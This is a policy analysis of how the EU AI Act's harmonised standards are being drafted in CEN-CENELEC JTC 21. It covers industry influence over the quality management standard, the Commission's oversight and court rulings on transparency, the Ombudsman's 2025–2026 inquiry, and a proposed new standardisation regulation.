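The best-documented attempt to influence the content of an AI Act standard concerns quality management, the written policies, procedures and responsibilities through which a provider ensures that its products comply. An anonymous expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42 said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use SC 42's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for Article 17. A Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

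The companies had an ordinary commercial reason to want this. Roberts and Ziosi found that most international AI standards had few users, but that firms were starting to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. A company that had already changed its procedures to meet the standard would save money if the same work also gave it the presumption of conformity in the EU.

Many JTC 21 experts thought that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the standard was about an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act was about products. A company can follow excellent procedures and still sell a CV-sorting tool that rejects qualified women.

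The deeper problem was the ISO definition of risk. Because it starts from the organisation's own objectives, a company can weigh lost profits and opportunities against harm to people, which could change its decisions. Suppose the maker of the CV tool would spend €300,000 to retrain it and lose €500,000 in sales from the delay. If it leaves the tool alone, it expects to pay €200,000 in legal claims. Under the ISO definition, all three sums belong in the same calculation, and the company saves €600,000 by leaving the bias in place. The company could still decide to fix the tool, but its risk assessment would give it a reason not to.

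Under the Act's definition of risk, the company has to estimate how likely the tool is to reject a qualified woman wrongly and how serious the consequences are for her. Lost sales don't reduce that risk. The company could still consider them when deciding whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", because Article 9 does not say what may count towards that judgment. But it would first have to record the harm to applicants as the risk, not just the cost to itself.

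The experts eventually agreed to start a separate European project, which became EN 18286, and to go through the text line by line, departing from international standards only where they had to. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor the Commission says whether the Commission found against ISO/IEC 42001 before or after this agreement, so it is unclear whether the committee would have rejected the standard without the Commission.

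Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. For critics, this is the strongest part of the case, because an international text that companies had helped to write became the starting point for a European one, and people with less time had to spend it explaining why the text was unsuitable. The delay also made smaller companies wait longer for a standard to follow. Yet quality management was the first of the ten areas to be finished, so this delay alone cannot explain why the other nine are late. It may have contributed, since Working Group 2 is also responsible for the risk management standard.

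Defenders of the process emphasize that the push failed. Experts objected, the Commission agreed with them about the standard, and following the ISO text did not give companies a presumption of conformity. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a shift in the final rule, so this looks like only an attempt.

Even the evidence of an attempt is weaker than it first appears. Hallensleben and the Commission confirm that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit, but only the anonymous expert says that large technology firms led the push for it. Somebody would probably have proposed it anyway, because CEN and CENELEC's agreements with the international bodies already favour international texts that meet European needs. The same expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the committee's notion of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. That suggests that the definition was written for general use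 and didn't suit a law, more than that companies devised it to weaken the AI Act.

International texts can clash with local law for similar reasons. Roberts and Ziosi cite the American "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. A tool that shortlisted 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women would just pass. One interviewee said that UK equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard based on this rule there.

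ISO/IEC 42001 was rejected, but it is unclear how much of its content survived in EN 18286. Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation eighteen months before the European standard came out, while the line-by-line work was still going on. Finding out would require comparing the final text with both the ISO standard and Article 17, as well as access to the confidential drafts to see who proposed each difference. The same applies to the rest of JTC 21's programme. According to the committee's own progress chart, more than a third of the standards it was developing in late 2024 had high or very high similarity to ISO/IEC texts.

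Gornet's interviews suggest that the main risk may be vague standards, which are harder to blame on anyone. She found that the emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. In her account, the standards bodies avoided hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. She warned that JTC 21's planned framework for trustworthy AI could largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

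## Whether public oversight corrects the imbalance

A committee in which companies have most of the time and money could still produce sound standards if a public authority reliably caught weak ones. The European Commission says it supervises the work before, during and after drafting, and it did refuse to cite the lift standard. The AI standards are harder to check because the Act is vague about how much risk is acceptable.

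### What the Commission can catch

Five of the seven European Commission officials registered in JTC 21 work in the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that attending meetings helps these officials catch early the problems that would otherwise force it to reject a finished standard. They have some influence, since criticism from the Commission led to the full redraft of the cybersecurity standard. But they can't tell from the committee's membership list when experts from several countries work for the same company.

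In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards, using the checklist the Commission will apply to the final texts. The main problems they found concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not say whether the drafts were too vague or too detailed, and it did not list weak protection of fundamental rights among the main problems. The drafts may have protected those rights adequately, or the checklist may be poor at detecting weak protection.

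There is some reason to doubt the checklist. Under one criterion, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. That suits a lift better than Article 9, which is largely about what a company does to manage risk. A risk management standard that let the CV tool's maker set its own criteria would meet the rule against interpreting the law, but could fail the one against leaving room for arbitrary choices. The outcome would depend on which criterion the officials thought more important. Some of them would also be assessing a text after their own unit had advised its drafters.

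Formal objections by member states or the European Parliament are a slow remedy. The European Commission's *Draft Summary Record of the 22nd meeting of the CoS* (2021), from the committee that oversees EU standardisation, mentions 15 open objections, some apparently from before 2013. The Netherlands had objected to a standard for electric bicycles in August 2019, and the Commission was now presenting a draft decision that proposed citing the standard. Governments can evidently object before citation too, although the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman describes only objections made afterwards. If the Commission had already cited a standard, companies could normally keep relying on it while an objection was pending.

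The Commission could also write common specifications. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this when, among other things, standards miss their deadline or don't adequately address fundamental rights. The deadlines have passed, so the Commission probably has grounds to act, but in February 2026 it said it might issue guidance instead. Guidance can help a company understand Article 9, but following it doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity.

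The Commission will find it harder to refuse a weak standard as December 2027 approaches if it has no common specifications ready to use instead. If JTC 21 delivered a poor risk management standard that autumn, the Commission could reject it, but the maker of the CV tool would then have to comply with Article 9 without any standard. The Commission would therefore be under pressure to accept the text and promise improvements later.

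### The faster procedure of October 2025

The delays have led CEN and CENELEC to change their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes measures that their technical boards adopted in mid-October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments", and the public enquiry would proceed as normal. If the enquiry's outcome was positive, the drafts would skip the formal vote.

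The measures shorten the drafting and can remove the final vote, but they don't shorten the enquiry. They make the enquiry less useful, because when CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, after it has published the first.

For example, an equality body might point out during the enquiry that the draft lets the CV tool's maker test for bias against women and against disabled people without also testing for bias against disabled women. If the national members approved the draft anyway, JTC 21 would publish it with the gap. The Commission's final assessment would then be the last chance to keep that version from being cited. If the Commission cited it, the company could rely on it until a corrected version replaced it.

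CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted "institutional partners" and the Annex III organisations. They did not say whether any of those consulted had objected, or who would sit in the drafting group. Limiting the group to active experts makes sense when time is short, but it favours people whose employers pay them to be active, and these people tend to work for large companies. An ANEC or SBS expert could also qualify, and a small group could have a better mix of members than the full committee.

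The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but in late October of that year only the quality management standard was finished. The new procedure reduced the opportunities to change the text, and so far there is little sign that it has sped up the work, though progress might have been even slower without it.

### Two court rulings and their limits

Critics of the standard-setting process rely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction*, from October 2016, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

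In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards bodies' work or for how they produce it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in her letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), that this position seemed difficult to reconcile with the case law.

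The Commission replied that it fully accepts responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the result, but not for the technical content. It also listed improvements made since the ruling, including guidance for officials on checking standards before citation and its handbook on standardisation. But the edition of the handbook it listed dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.

The second case, *Public.Resource.Org*, began when the Commission refused to give two non-profit organisations four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. EU law on access to documents requires the Commission to withhold any whose release would harm someone's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In March 2024 the Court found such an interest because the standards were part of EU law and people must be able to read the law. An article on the judgment,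 *Is it really all about the money*, predicts serious consequences for the standards bodies, which own the copyright and rely on sales to fund their work.

Because of this ruling, a job applicant should be able to read a cited standard on risk management without buying it. But the standard won't show who proposed or opposed its definition of acceptable risk. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that there is also a clear overriding public interest in knowing who employs the people who write such rules.

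The Commission rejects this extension. It argues that a standard has legal effects only after citation, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law. It concludes that the ruling creates no public interest in releasing them, and says it must refuse because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The argument's first step is reasonable, but its conclusion goes too far. There may be a public interest in seeing how a rule is made as well as in reading the result. The EU's General Court accepted something similar for legislation in *De Capitani* (2018), when it annulled the European Parliament's refusal to release working tables from negotiations on an unfinished law. That precedent is not decisive for CEN and CENELEC because, unlike the Parliament, they are private organisations with copyrights to protect.

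The commercial argument is also stronger for some documents than for others. A company that could get the final draft for free might not buy the standard, but a list of the experts' employers is no substitute for the standard. The Commission gave Corporate Europe Observatory a second reason for keeping minutes from the public, which was to protect personal data. Publishing only the names of organisations would largely meet that concern. The French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish the membership of their AI committees.

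Even a court ruling in favour of disclosure might not be enough, because the access law covers only documents that EU institutions hold. The Commission says it does not receive JTC 21's minutes directly, and the documents are on a platform that CEN and the international body ISO own. Five officials in the Commission's AI Office unit can log in to the committee's folders, but whether this means the Commission "holds" the documents is a separate legal question.

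CEN and CENELEC's internal rules restrict working documents to the bodies taking part in the work. When participants use information from a meeting, the code of conduct also forbids them to reveal other participants' identities or affiliations without consent, unless those details are in the official minutes. A union expert who noticed that several delegates worked for the same company could therefore describe the pattern in public but not name the company. These rules may help experts speak freely, but they also explain why so much of the evidence about JTC 21 comes from anonymous sources.

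### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory used the access law to ask the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the risk management standard. It also sent a legal paper it had commissioned, which argued that standardisation must follow the rule of law. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July. The Commission answered the access request in August, saying that it did not hold the documents, and the group did not ask for a review.

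The complaint demanded that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their interests and clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests in the committees. Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She sent 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including the results of the Commission's interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

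After the Commission's reply of 12 February 2026, the inquiry narrowed to transparency. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, said that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the work and tried to include more people, but that "important issues" remained about public access to the process. She pointed out that *Public.Resource.Org* had left open whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing minutes and lists of participants. She also asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

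European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to increase civil society participation, and subjected standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made suggestions that the summary does not list. Two days later, her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

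The Ombudsman's decision is stronger evidence for the Commission than its own description of its checks, because her team had inspected internal documents, including some from the standards bodies. But the Official Journal had cited only one AI Act standard by then, so the finding is weak evidence of how the review will deal with the others. The Ombudsman also has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. She judged whether the Commission had behaved properly, and it could have done so even if companies dominated the committee.

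Her wording on transparency is also cautious. In April she asked whether the Commission could *require* openness, but in November she urged the Commission to *encourage* it. She may have concluded that the Commission's legal powers are limited. Her suggestions are also not binding.

The Commission's standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027 and will probably have to be extended or replaced if the remaining standards are late. That would give the Commission an obvious opportunity to ask CEN and CENELEC to publish members' affiliations and meeting summaries as part of the work. They could decline, but they would then be refusing a major EU project to keep a membership list confidential.

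### What each remedy would change

Publishing experts' affiliations would be easy and would largely settle whether companies and consultancies have a majority in JTC 21. It would also show which firms had experts in several national delegations. Consultants' clients are harder to check because the contracts are private, but the EU already asks consultancies on its lobbying register to name the clients they represent before EU institutions. Requiring a similar declaration for standards work would at least make hiding a client a breach of the rules.

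Neither measure would show who had changed a text. The Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation, offer a model. The European Ombudsman says their minutes should in principle allow "a detailed understanding of the positions expressed by participants". With minutes like that, an outsider could see whether a committee dropped a limit on the CV tool's bias because a company objected or because everyone thought legislators should decide. Some negotiation would probably move to private conversations, but a partial record would be better than none.

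Those expert-group rules came partly from an earlier inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Her 2017 decision recorded that the Commission had reformed the rules in 2016, during her investigation and after calls from the European Parliament and civil society. Non-binding pressure can therefore work. But the Commission runs its own expert groups, so it could change their rules directly, and the Ombudsman had made formal recommendations rather than suggestions.

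Rules on balance would be harder to transfer to JTC 21, because the Commission chooses the members of its own expert groups, whereas 34 national members appoint JTC 21's experts. Only a few people write most of the text, so a quota could change the membership list without changing who those people are. Paying civil society experts for their time would probably do more to correct the imbalance.

Another option is to give consumer groups and unions a vote. Four extra votes would rarely decide the outcome among 34 national members, though they could make objections harder to ignore. Legislators would have to approve the change, because a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation reserves these votes for the national bodies' representatives.

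### The proposal for a new regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications as a back-up. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute and companies use "interim outputs" to support their claims of conformity.

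The proposal also addresses participation, but mainly for business. When the European Commission asked for views in September 2025, it promised a more inclusive process, "especially for SMEs [small and medium-sized enterprises] and startups". Including more small firms could weaken the largest companies' influence over a committee without adding anyone who represents job applicants. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) also lists new requirements on transparency and inclusivity among the proposal's main elements. Their value to critics of JTC 21 will depend on whether they cover affiliations and minutes.

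Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source technology, welcomed the proposal because it expects open-source groups to benefit. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reported that SMEunited, which represents small firms in Brussels, warned that the text could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, SBS, SMEunited and a builders' federation supported the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation. Before the proposal came out, CEN and CENELEC had supported revising the regulation together with the EU's general rules on products, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act*.

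Two of the changes could affect the dispute over secrecy. The Commission's case for keeping drafts confidential depends on their having no legal effect until they are cited. That case would be weaker, at least for the text used, if the maker of the CV tool could use an unfinished standard to support its claim of conformity. Bringing in other standards organisations could make drafting less open, because some of them may be more closed than CEN and CENELEC or depend more on large companies.

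The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, so JTC 21 will probably finish much of its remaining work under the existing regulation.
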